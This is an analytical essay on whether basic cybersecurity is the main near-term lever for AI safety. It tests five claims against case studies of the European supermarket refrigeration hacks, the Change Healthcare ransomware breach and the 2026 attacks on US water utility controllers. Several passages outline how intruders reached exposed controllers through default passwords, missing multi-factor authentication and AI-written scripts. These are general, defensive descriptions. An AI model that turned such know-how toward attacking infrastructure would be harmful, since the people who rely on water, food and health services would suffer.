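# Cybersecurity as the main near-term lever for AI safety: infrastructure, scams and basic defence

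## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, and the services that run on them, from theft, spying and sabotage. AI safety is the effort to understand and prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Many people in that field worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Some analysts think more ordinary harms are the ones most worth preventing in the next few years. AI makes it easier to break into a badly protected hospital or water utility, and to trick a pensioner or a finance department into handing over money. These analysts would put money and attention first into basic defence, meaning routine security work such as strong logins, updates, removing systems from the open internet, backups and payment checks.

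It helps to take the position apart, because its parts need different evidence. There are five claims:

1. Most of the harm from AI in the next few years will come from people misusing it.
2. The harm will fall mainly on weakly protected critical infrastructure (services whose failure hurts the public quickly, such as water, power, hospitals, food supply and payments) and on victims of fraud.
3. AI mostly makes known kinds of attack cheaper, and seldom makes new kinds possible.
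4. Defences that already exist would stop much of the harm.
5. Those defences are short of money and effort, so extra effort there does more good than it would elsewhere.

Claims 1 to 4 describe attacks and defences. The practical conclusion depends on claim 5, which ranks priorities and needs a separate argument because it can be false even if the other four are true. Even if criminals using chatbots cause most AI harm and better logins would stop most of them, companies may already be buying those logins about as fast as they can install them. Or a rarer but much larger danger may be so neglected that the same money would do more good there.

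### How a break-in proceeds

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. In the survey stage of an attack on a small hospital, for example, the attacker runs a scanning tool across the internet and finds the hospital's remote-access server, which shows its make and version to anyone who connects. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets to a point where an attack can begin. The attacker might connect to the server, or might send staff a phishing email, a message that tricks the reader into opening a malicious file or typing a password into a fake site.

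In the breach, the attacker uses a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. Sometimes the attacker needs no program because nobody changed the default password. In the last stage, the attacker explores the network, tries to take over an administrator's account, and carries out the purpose of the break-in. Often this is to install ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment.

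The defender has a chance to disrupt the attack at every stage. A server that is not on the open internet does not appear in the scan. A patch, a software update that removes a vulnerability, makes the matching exploit useless. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, removes most of a stolen password's value. A hospital that can restore its records from backups has less reason to pay a ransom, though backups do not keep attackers out.

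How well these measures work depends on the attacker's tools. According to the NCSC, attackers usually start with tools that anyone can download, which work because organisations neglect the basics. A better-funded attacker may have a zero-day exploit, which uses a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched. The agency concedes that such tools can get past basic controls. Once defenders discover a custom-made exploit, other attackers copy it, sometimes within a few days.

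Fraud can succeed without a technical breach. If a caller posing as a supplier persuades an accounts clerk to send a payment, every computer involved may have worked as intended. The basic defence against this is a payment check, such as calling the supplier on a number already on file.

### Why machinery is hard to patch

Much critical infrastructure runs on operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, switches and refrigeration. A common example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates machinery. In a waterworks, a PLC might read the level in a tank and start a pump when the level drops. Such equipment used to be isolated, with its own wiring and protocols. Operators have since moved it onto ordinary network technology, which is cheap and lets staff run a site remotely, but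 the move has removed much of that isolation.

Operational technology is harder to patch than an office laptop, which the IT department can update automatically with little disruption beyond a restart. If something breaks on the laptop, somebody restarts it again. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency, explains the difference. Both the vendor and the operator have to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, and the operator has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Some processes cannot stop and start without harming production. There may also be no update to install. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while operational technology often lasts ten to fifteen and sometimes longer, so many sites depend on operating systems that their makers no longer support. Older devices may lack encryption or even password protection,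 and have no spare computing capacity to add them. An operator who installs another company's security product without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support.

Priorities also differ, since an office worries first about the secrecy and accuracy of its data, while a plant worries about explosions, injuries and spoiled product. NIST says bluntly, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." The affordable defences for an old controller are therefore mostly outside the machine itself. The operator can take it off the open internet and require multi-factor authentication for any remote access that has to remain. People who describe basic defence as cheap are usually thinking of laptops.

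### A simple model of loss

The case for basic defence fits in one line of arithmetic:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × damage

Expected loss here means the average over many years, or over many similar victims. Suppose that a clinic faces 20 attempted break-ins a year, that each has a 1% chance of success, and that a successful one does $500,000 of damage. Now let AI raise the number of attempts tenfold, and let a basic control cut the chance of success to a tenth. (All the numbers are invented.)

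| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no control | 20 | 1% | $100,000 |
| No AI, control | 20 | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| AI, no control | 200 | 1% | $1,000,000 |
| AI, control | 200 | 0.1% | $100,000 |

The control returns the clinic to its level of risk before AI. It would have saved $90,000 a year before AI, and it saves $900,000 a year afterwards. If it costs $150,000 a year to run, it was not worth buying before but is now. If attempts succeed or fail independently, AI raises the chance of at least one break-in during the year from 18% to 87%, and the control lowers it to 18% again.

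A single control can have such a large effect because an attacker has to get through every stage of an attack. The chance of overall success is therefore the chance of passing the first stage, times the chance of passing the second given the first, and so on. Four stages at 50% each give about 6%. If the defender cuts any one of them to 5%, the total falls to about 0.6%. Gains for the attacker multiply too, so an AI that raises each of the four stages from 50% to 60% doubles the total to 13%.

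The model doesn't account for flaws in the control. If the control has one, the 200 attempts are no longer independent, because an attack that gets past it once will probably get past it again. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI increases more than the number of attempts. If AI also doubles both the chance of success and the damage from each success, the same control leaves the clinic with four times its original loss.

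Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a fuller version of the formula for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They separated the number of attackers from the attempts each one makes, broke each attack into steps, and estimated AI uplift, the extra success, speed or scale an attacker gets from AI compared with the tools already available. With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most steeply for phishing by amateurs. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, which suggests reading the tenfold rise in the example as an increase in the number of attackers. No single factor dominated, which is a reason not to hold the other factors fixed.

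The estimates are uncertain. Most came from language models simulating experts. Nine human specialists assessed one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

### Who makes the argument, and how far they take it

The clinic that sensibly declined the control is a small example of what David Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, calls being "secure by apathy". An unpatched mail server or an internet-connected alarm clock is safe as long as nobody bothers to attack it. In the model's terms, an attack would have a high chance of success, but the number of attempts is close to zero. Manheim, writing in late 2025, expects cheap language models to end this protection. He argues that if attackers can run thousands of copies at once, even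 a success rate of a couple of percent would overwhelm incident responders.

He makes nearly the full argument but stops short in two places. He grants that engineered pathogens, terrorism and human extinction would each be worse than a cyberattack, but gives cybersecurity priority because the harm is nearer and because, at least for terrorism and disease, large efforts are already under way. He does not compare what another dollar would buy in each field, so claim 5 remains an assertion. His remedies also go well beyond basic defence to include verified code for operating systems, phone networks that authenticate callers, labels on AI output and legal liability for AI companies, none of which a hospital could put in place by itself.

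An economic argument leads to a similar conclusion. An economist who distrusts sudden jumps will expect risk to rise continuously as AI improves, rather than begin at some threshold called superintelligence. On this view, theft and sabotage by AI are early, less severe forms of the same risk, and learning to price and contain them is already AI safety work. The favoured instrument is cyber insurance, since insurers have a financial reason to measure risk and charge careless customers more. Cyber insurance is still a small business compared with the losses it might cover. Insurers have little history to go on, and a single flaw can hit thousands of customers at once. They also try to exclude attacks by states as acts of war.

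This reasoning supports attention to present harm, but it doesn't establish claim 5 either. A continuous curve can still turn steeply upwards, in which case most of the danger lies further along it. Someone who accepts continuity may be more worried about catastrophe than someone who believes in a threshold. A case for insurance also doesn't show whether the next dollar should go to premiums, patches or research on AI models.

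Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, made a related argument in early 2024 in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*. He argued that power grids and water plants had kept running largely because the states able to attack them held back, and that AI might give the same ability to groups with less to lose. He called this a "cyberattack overhang". Newman wanted far more systematic defence, but he also wanted governments to regulate the development of dangerous models and access to them. The second policy is nonproliferation, which means restricting models, weights or access to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading widely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity of a system or society to withstand harm, recover and adapt. The choice between these approaches depends heavily on open-weight models, whose developers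 publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter the models.

### What would count for or against each claim

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets out research priorities from more than 100 contributors, is the clearest recent statement on claim 1. It reports steep growth in misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual imagery, but this growth does not mean that misuse accounts for most AI harm. The paper also lists damage to chatbot users' mental health, which can happen without any criminal involvement.

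Claim 2 covers both fraud and infrastructure, but annual losses are more informative about fraud. Manheim cites FBI data in which reported internet-crime losses approach $20 billion a year and grow by about 40% annually. Scams and cryptocurrency losses make up most of the total, and hacking only a small fraction. These figures cover all internet crime, whether or not it involved AI. Annual losses are a poor guide to infrastructure risk because one serious incident at a water plant could matter more than many years without one.

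The evidence for claim 3 is better. Verizon (2026) studied breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, and Insurance Journal (2026) quotes its conclusion that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". Verizon added that this assessment might be obsolete by publication. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI had mainly sped up or scaled existing methods. It could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent overall, because better detection would also raise the count.

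Attacks that use known techniques can still be new. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had banned for malicious activity over one year. Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks, with 69% seeking help to develop tools, chiefly malware. Only 6.5% used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network. The researchers rated 33% of users medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The most dangerous attacker used fairly ordinary techniques but stood out for using software that let the model carry out one stage after another with little human help.

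The discovery of new flaws is a bigger threat to claim 3, and through it to claim 4. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If zero-days become easy to find, attackers will depend less on missed patches, and basic controls will stop a smaller share of attacks. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, so the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how far a technology helps attackers compared with defenders, given what each must spend. ekr (2026), in a July draft on AI security policy, judges that the balance now favours attackers and may do so for some time.

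However, even old flaws often stay open. TechTarget reports from Verizon's data that 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38%, and the median fix took 43 days. These figures support claim 4 because they show how much available protection goes unused. They also show its limit, because a patch applied on day 43 does not protect against an exploit that spreads within the first week.

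They do not settle claim 5. Newman put spending on security products in the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the field as a whole is hardly short of money, and he warned that trustworthy figures for the damage are hard to find. His better argument for underinvestment is that much of the cost of a breach falls on third parties, as when a company loses its customers' data and the customers suffer the identity theft. Suppose the clinic bears only $50,000 of the $500,000 and its patients bear the rest. With AI, the control still saves $900,000 a year in total, but it saves the clinic only $90,000, which is less than the $150,000 price, so the clinic will not buy it. A subsidy, or a rule that made the clinic pay for its patients' losses, would change that.

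## Break-ins that needed no AI: supermarket refrigeration and Change Healthcare

The clinic in that example is imaginary, but much richer organisations have also lacked simple protections. In October and November 2026, attackers spoiled food in supermarkets across Europe by taking over refrigeration controllers. In February 2024, a ransomware gang used a stolen password to halt a large part of American medical billing. Neither group needed AI, so the two cases give a baseline for judging how much AI helps attackers.

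### How attackers spoiled the food

A supermarket may have dozens of refrigerated cabinets and cold rooms, with one supervisory controller coordinating them all. The controllers involved in France included the AK-SM system manager, made by the Danish company Danfoss. According to IntelFusions' *France warns of mass hacks of Danfoss store controllers* (2026), the AK-SM logs temperatures, raises alarms and lets service engineers monitor the equipment remotely through a web page.

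Freezers regularly stop cooling and briefly warm their coils to melt the frost that builds up on them. On the night of Sunday 11 October, attackers remotely switched on this defrost function in hundreds of French shops. They did not have to break any machinery, because a freezer left in defrost keeps heating. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a count by the broadcaster BFMTV of about 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 belonging to Coopérative U. Intermarché's owner said that refrigerators in around 150 of its shops were heated to 50°C for six hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Fires started, food spoiled after hackers heat supermarket fridges in France*. A third chain, E. Leclerc, also confirmed an attack. CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (2026) mentions fires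 as well as spoiled food.

A second wave followed on 2 November. It hit dozens of supermarkets in Belgium, Luxembourg, Estonia and Sweden, as well as some British meat suppliers, according to InternetUA's *М’ясна галузь Великої Британії постраждала від кібератак, які уразили супермаркети по Європі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of BBC reporting. One supplier's cold rooms, which were empty at the time, heated up to 100°C. Danfoss confirmed to the Danish press that its products were involved again, as B.T.'s *Danfoss er igen ramt i cyberangreb* (2026) reported. Across both waves, shops threw away millions of euros' worth of food, according to Reuters' *UK Tackles Fridge and Freezer Vulnerability After Wave of European Hacks* (2026).

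### Three causes and one control

Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, named three causes of the French attack: the equipment was old and no longer received updates, it was connected directly to the internet, and it still had its default passwords. Burrows (2026), in *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, also reports his judgement that this was not an AI attack. An attacker who can find the login page and knows the factory password has little use for a chatbot, though somebody may have asked one for help with a script.

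How the intruders got in is less certain than Horne's list suggests. In August 2026, *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* (Zaltzman, 2026) described several vulnerabilities in one model, the AK-SM 800A, including a hidden "code-of-the-day" mechanism that an intruder could abuse to get past the normal login. Danfoss had already fixed them in new firmware, the software built into the device. Two months before the French attack, *Warning to update controllers* (Climate Control News, 2026) passed on the advice to install it. Martin, writing just after the attack, could not say whether the intruders had used these flaws. The BBC's later account attributes the break-in to weaknesses that researchers had found months earlier, but default passwords would have let an intruder in without any software flaw.

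Changing the default password stops only an intruder who relies on it. New firmware stops only an intruder who relies on a flaw it fixes, and an unsupported device has no new firmware to install. Taking the web page off the open internet stops both intruders because neither can reach the login screen, so owners can choose this control without knowing how an intruder got in. France's national cyber agency put this control first in its alert of 12 October. IntelFusions notes that the alert named no particular flaw and told owners to disconnect the controllers or restrict who could reach them.

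Most French owners seem to have found it easy to take their controllers off the internet once they wanted to. Poireault (2026), in *France*, reports that the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in the country had fallen by 71% by 15 October, four days after the attack. Some owners may have just pulled out a cable in a hurry. A shop that gives up remote access has to pay for more engineers' visits, and keeping it safely requires a protected connection. Even so, four days is quick for operational technology, where an operator may need weeks to schedule a patch.

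They had not done it before because remote access is convenient and, until that October, an open controller had probably done most owners no harm. Manheim calls this "secure by apathy". Responsibility was also unclear. Intermarché's owner said that Danfoss managed the affected systems and that it was up to the supplier to file a criminal complaint. A shop that thinks its supplier looks after security has no reason to check the connection itself. The French experience did not protect other countries either. The alert came three weeks before the second wave, but the attackers still found enough open Danfoss equipment to carry it out.

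British food businesses mostly used other equipment and appeared safe until refrigeration consultants at Omega Solutions found a serious flaw in controllers from a British company, Resource Data Management. An intruder would have needed a particular piece of hardware, but anyone could buy it. InternetUA's *Велика Британія таємно захистила тисячі холодильників від хакерів після масштабних кібератак* (2026), again drawing on the BBC, describes an operation by the NCSC, security specialists, the environment ministry and the food regulator to protect tens of thousands of devices in supermarkets, warehouses, restaurants and hotels. The BBC revealed it on 20 November. Closing one connection may be easy for a single shop, but finding and fixing a weakness across a whole country's refrigeration took several organisations weeks of secret work.

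### A stolen password at Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse owned by UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. When a clinic treats a patient or a pharmacy fills a prescription, Change passes the claim to the patient's insurer and sends back the insurer's answer. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year.

Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, described the break-in at Change Healthcare to two congressional committees on 1 May 2024. On 12 February, criminals used compromised login details to enter a Citrix portal, which lets staff open their work desktops remotely. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication. The intruders, part of a ransomware operation known as ALPHV or BlackCat, moved through the network and copied data. On 21 February, they set off ransomware that encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth cut Change's connections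 to stop it spreading.

That decision protected other networks, but it also stopped the claims. Pharmacists could no longer find out in seconds what a patient's insurance would pay, so some patients paid the full price or went without their medicine. Hospitals kept treating patients but could not bill for their care. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. By the time of Witty's testimony, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to providers in early payments and interest-free loans.

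Witty confirmed that he had approved a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin. The operators of ALPHV apparently kept all of it, including the share due to the partner who had carried out the attack, and a second group called RansomHub then demanded money for the same data. UnitedHealth eventually told the US Department of Health and Human Services that the breach had affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population. The company reported a cost of about $3.1 billion for 2024, of which about $2.2 billion was spent on the response and the rest was lost business. The ransom was less than 1% of that total. These figures exclude losses to clinics, pharmacies and patients, so the full cost was higher.

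Multi-factor authentication on the portal would have broken this chain. It typically costs a few dollars per user per month, which UnitedHealth, with revenue of about $372 billion in 2023, could afford. The company's policy already required it on internet-facing systems. Witty said that Change, which UnitedHealth had bought in October 2022, had older technology that UnitedHealth was still upgrading, but he could not yet say why this server lacked the protection.

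This complicates claim 5, that basic defences are short of money and effort, because more money would not obviously have helped here. Somebody had to list every remote login that came with the purchase and check each one, which is dull work and easy to leave unfinished. Public bodies have the same problem. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes the ransomware attack that crippled the council of Scotland's Western Isles in November 2023. Auditors found that the council had known of many of the vulnerabilities since 2021–22 and had never fixed them.

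Multi-factor authentication would have stopped this login, but the gang might still have found another way in. Five months earlier, attackers working with ALPHV had got into the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee. An attacker who persuades a help desk to reset an account can get past multi-factor authentication. Witty also testified that the attack had locked up Change's backups, which were not isolated from its main systems. Isolated backups would have shortened the outage, but they would not have prevented the theft of records.

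The harm was also so large because many pharmacies and hospitals depended on one company, a problem that no login control addresses. They could have secured their own networks perfectly and still lost their income for weeks. A second clearinghouse to switch to would have helped, but keeping one ready costs money every year.

### What AI could have added

An attacker already has a very high chance of success against an exposed controller with a factory password, so AI can hardly raise that part of the expected loss. It could still increase the number of attempts by helping more people find such devices and work out how to operate them. An attacker might also use AI to plan a more harmful command. Martin reports that Zaltzman's team at the security company Claroty had shown that an intruder could make a controller stop the cooling while still showing normal readings to people in the shop. The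 team found over 2,700 such controllers on the open internet.

The Change Healthcare case is more complicated because the intruders spent nine days inside the network without being noticed. An AI agent that did the same work in an afternoon would leave defenders much less time to detect it. But speed does not help an attacker who cannot log in, or reach a refrigeration controller that has been disconnected from the internet. Controls at the point of entry therefore keep much of their value as attackers get faster, provided that AI does not also give them another way in.

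These losses should not be counted as harm from AI, though, because they happened without it. The owners had good reason to fix both weaknesses even if AI had never improved. The two cases therefore support claim 4, that existing defences would stop much of the harm, more than they support claim 1, that misuse will cause most of the harm from AI. Anyone who wants to pay for basic defence out of an AI safety budget also needs further evidence that AI will make such attacks more frequent or more damaging.

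### The British forecast for 2028

The NCSC made a forecast of that kind on 3 November 2026, the day after the second refrigeration wave. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports the agency's main prediction that, by 2028, a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure will "highly likely" involve malware that uses AI. On the scale British intelligence assessors use, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The agency is equally confident that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then.

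The prediction about ransomware is easy to overinterpret, because a single attack would fulfil it, even one that did little damage and that the same gang could have carried out without AI. The Change Healthcare attack would have counted if its ransomware had contained an AI component, though the harm might have been the same.

The review is more informative about how attackers will use AI. Burrows reports that the agency thinks attackers are more likely to improve and scale existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. O'Sullivan adds that it does not generally expect them to hand entire attacks to autonomous systems. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the relevant chapter of the review, predicts that attacks will become faster, larger in scale and more efficient, with little change in attackers' goals. This fits claim 3, that AI mostly makes known kinds of attack cheaper.

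Yet in late October, governments and companies had been rushing to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Edinburgh's council took its website offline. This is consistent with the forecast, which is about what attackers will mostly do, because breaking into a public web server is an old technique even when the flaw is new. But an organisation is still exposed if its server has a flaw that nobody has patched yet, and it can't keep a public website off the internet as it could a refrigeration controller.

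Recent incidents in Britain look much like the two cases here. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attacker exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote service, misusing a valid account or sending a phishing message, according to Constantin. Basic controls may not have prevented all of these, because attacks on public-facing applications can use either a flaw that is two years old or one that the software's maker has never heard of.

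Most attacks on infrastructure also appear to be linked to states rather than criminals. Horne said in a lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports his estimate that about three-quarters had links to states. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people. States have the resources to keep trying after the easy ways in are closed, so evidence from opportunistic attacks on refrigerators probably overstates what basic defence would achieve against states.

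Horne's advice is mostly routine. He wants leaders to stop underinvesting in technology, to stop connecting systems to the internet unnecessarily, and to treat Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme of basic controls, as a starting point. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research cited in the review. The government's new spending is small by comparison and goes largely to more ambitious projects. O'Sullivan lists £60 million for AI agents that detect and respond to attacks, and £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. Such a centre could find an exposed refrigeration controller, but the owner would still have to act on the warning.

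## The attacks on American water systems in summer 2026

In late July 2026, intruders locked operators out of industrial computers at dozens of American water utilities. Some towns lost pressure in their pipes and told residents to boil their water. Three weeks later, US agencies warned that somebody was using AI to write attack scripts for a different make of controller. News reports often conflated the two events, but no public evidence shows that AI caused the disruption. The attacks are more useful for testing claim 5, that basic defences are short of money and effort, because a village waterworks is far poorer than a supermarket chain or UnitedHealth.

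### What happened in July

Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI between 27 and 30 July, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water. The attackers used the internet to reach programmable logic controllers made by Rockwell Automation and changed their network addresses, so operators could no longer reach them from the control room. They also set new passwords, in some cases by switching on password protection that the owner had left off. At least one organisation found altered programs in its controllers at several sites.

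The harm depended on what each controller did. If it only reported readings, operators could no longer see what the equipment was doing. If it also ran the equipment, they could lose control of it, and the harm then depended heavily on whether staff still knew how to work the pumps by hand. The FBI received reports of flooding and lost pressure. Water pressure normally keeps untreated groundwater from seeping into pipes through cracks, so when it drops, officials issue precautionary boil-water notices before anyone has found contamination. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported several such notices and long periods of manual operation, at utilities of all sizes. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that plant teams responded quickly and isolated the affected systems.

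More than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. By 5 August, at least 12 states had reported attacks, unnamed sources told CBS News (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*).

In late August, CISA gave its first count of targeted systems, which Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes as "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector. Some headlines reported this as 100 utilities, including SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. But CISA's "system" could also mean a single controller or modem, and one utility may own several. The count covers systems that attackers targeted, not necessarily ones they disrupted. Security Magazine judged that there was no significant disruption, which is fair for the country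 as a whole but less so for a town that was boiling its water.

### Who was responsible

Neither alert issued on 30 July named an attacker. Suspicion fell on Iran partly because federal agencies had warned earlier that month that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from several makers, including Rockwell (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). At the end of August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain.

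The main suspect is CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies tie to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had attacked American water utilities before. The joint advisory *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) reports that in late 2023 the group broke into controllers left on the open internet with default passwords and put an ideological message on their screens.

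The fullest evidence came on 30 November in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes a sustained campaign against exposed controllers at water, wastewater and energy organisations in the US and Britain, in which CyberAv3ngers moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group rented more than 65 servers over 18 months and loaded them with commercial engineering software. It wrote no custom malware, and its traffic could pass for an engineer's routine work.

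This makes CyberAv3ngers the most likely culprit, but it doesn't link the group to the attack on any particular town. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) lists the activity that Unit 42 confirmed from network data: a one-day scan of 16 organisations in November 2025, and contacts with state government and university networks in March 2026. Both came months before the lockouts. The account of rewritten safety logic comes from CISA.

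On 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) presented the same findings as evidence of a new campaign by the hackers behind the summer attacks. Some of the activity may not be new, because ThreatRoundup dates the group's preparations from January 2025 to July 2026. However, Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, saw the group still targeting PLCs after the summer, until at least 30 October, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). France has since blamed the refrigeration attacks on a Revolutionary Guard unit to which CyberAv3ngers probably belongs, although Recorded Future has not linked the group's servers to those attacks.

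### The British power plant

On 22 August, the Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown, at around the time the American attacks began. It said the incident did not affect the country's wider power supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a firm that protects industrial systems, told Sabin (2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*) that he had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were responsible, but did not know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached.

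Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted British energy organisations, which makes the link more plausible but does not show that the group shut down this plant. People outside the investigation cannot tell whether basic defence would have prevented the shutdown, because that depends on how the intruders got in. No public account of the incident contains evidence that the intruders used AI.

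### What the agencies said about AI

The official evidence on AI's role comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), advisory AA26-231A, which the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August. The advisory describes attackers who use commercial indexes of connected devices to look for Siemens controllers on the open internet. The attackers then have AI write scripts, drawing on published information about vulnerabilities and freely available code for communicating with the controllers. They disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. A working script can read and change data on a poorly protected controller.

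The agencies think the purpose is to learn about the targets, test the scripts and prepare for later disruption. They report that the attackers have both read data from controllers and written data to them, which goes beyond reconnaissance. They report no disruption and name no attacker. The targets include manufacturing, energy, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as well as water.

| | July attacks | Activity in AA26-231A |
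|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Rockwell controllers | Siemens controllers |
| What intruders did | Locked operators out and sometimes altered programs | Found exposed controllers, tested scripts, read and wrote data |
| Reported harm | Flooding, lost pressure, boil-water notices, manual operation | None |
| Attacker | Suspected Iran-backed hackers | Not named |
| Public evidence of AI | None | The agencies' statement that AI generated the scripts |

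The two could still be connected. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) calls a link likely, but that is the magazine's own inference. Sabin wrote that the AI-generated script targeted a device that played a key role in the water attacks. This is true only if "device" means PLCs in general, because as of 30 July the FBI had seen the lockouts only on Rockwell equipment.

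The agencies also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They might have recovered code with signs that a language model wrote it, or an AI company might have told them about an account. They say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, but they give no measurements. Industry specialists agree with the general point. Mueller told Sabin that attackers used to need the device itself or had to study its manuals at length. Brian Proctor, whose company tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time. Proctor also warned that causing disruption takes little effort once an attacker has finished the reconnaissance.

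AI could have helped with the July attacks without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts connected with CyberAv3ngers in October 2024, so the group had at least tried chatbots by then. Recorded Future reported this autumn that the group had since moved its use of AI from personal chatbot accounts into its own infrastructure. Between March and June 2026, the group equipped one of its machines for roughly one new kind of industrial system a month, and AI speeds up that sort of learning. But IntelFusions' detailed summary of Unit 42's findings does not mention AI, and an attacker hardly needs AI to get into a controller with no password.

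As with the refrigeration controllers, AI mainly increases the number of attempts and does little against a controller the attacker cannot reach. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, drew the same conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine, where he said the answer was closing the path to critical systems, "not simply better AI detection". OPSWAT sells products that do this, but the agencies give much the same advice.

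### Why water utilities are weak

Most American water systems are small. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) counts about 450 large systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer, or about 50,000 in total. The large and medium-sized systems serve most of the population. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* gives a total of 152,000 because it uses a wider legal category that includes places such as schools and campsites with their own water supply.

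Kramer and colleagues say that many small water systems fall below the "cyber poverty line", meaning they lack the money, staff and expertise for effective security. The idea comes from the security analyst Wendy Nather, who called it the security poverty line. An organisation below the line can't make much use of free advice. AA26-231A, for example, recommends that owners list every Siemens controller, test each update in a separate environment before installing it, and monitor the network with specialised intrusion-detection software. These steps are sensible for a chemical company, but a village whose only operator has other duties, such as clearing snow, has nowhere to test an update and perhaps nobody who would read the advisory.

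The owner often does not know that a controller is exposed. A contractor may have fitted a cellular modem years ago so that someone could check a remote pump without driving to it. According to CISA, such modems may be missing from the records and routine security scans of even well-run utilities. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers attacked in July were connected directly to a modem with no firewall. The FBI and EPA add that when one contractor sets up many customers in the same way, an attacker who gets into one can repeat the method on the rest.

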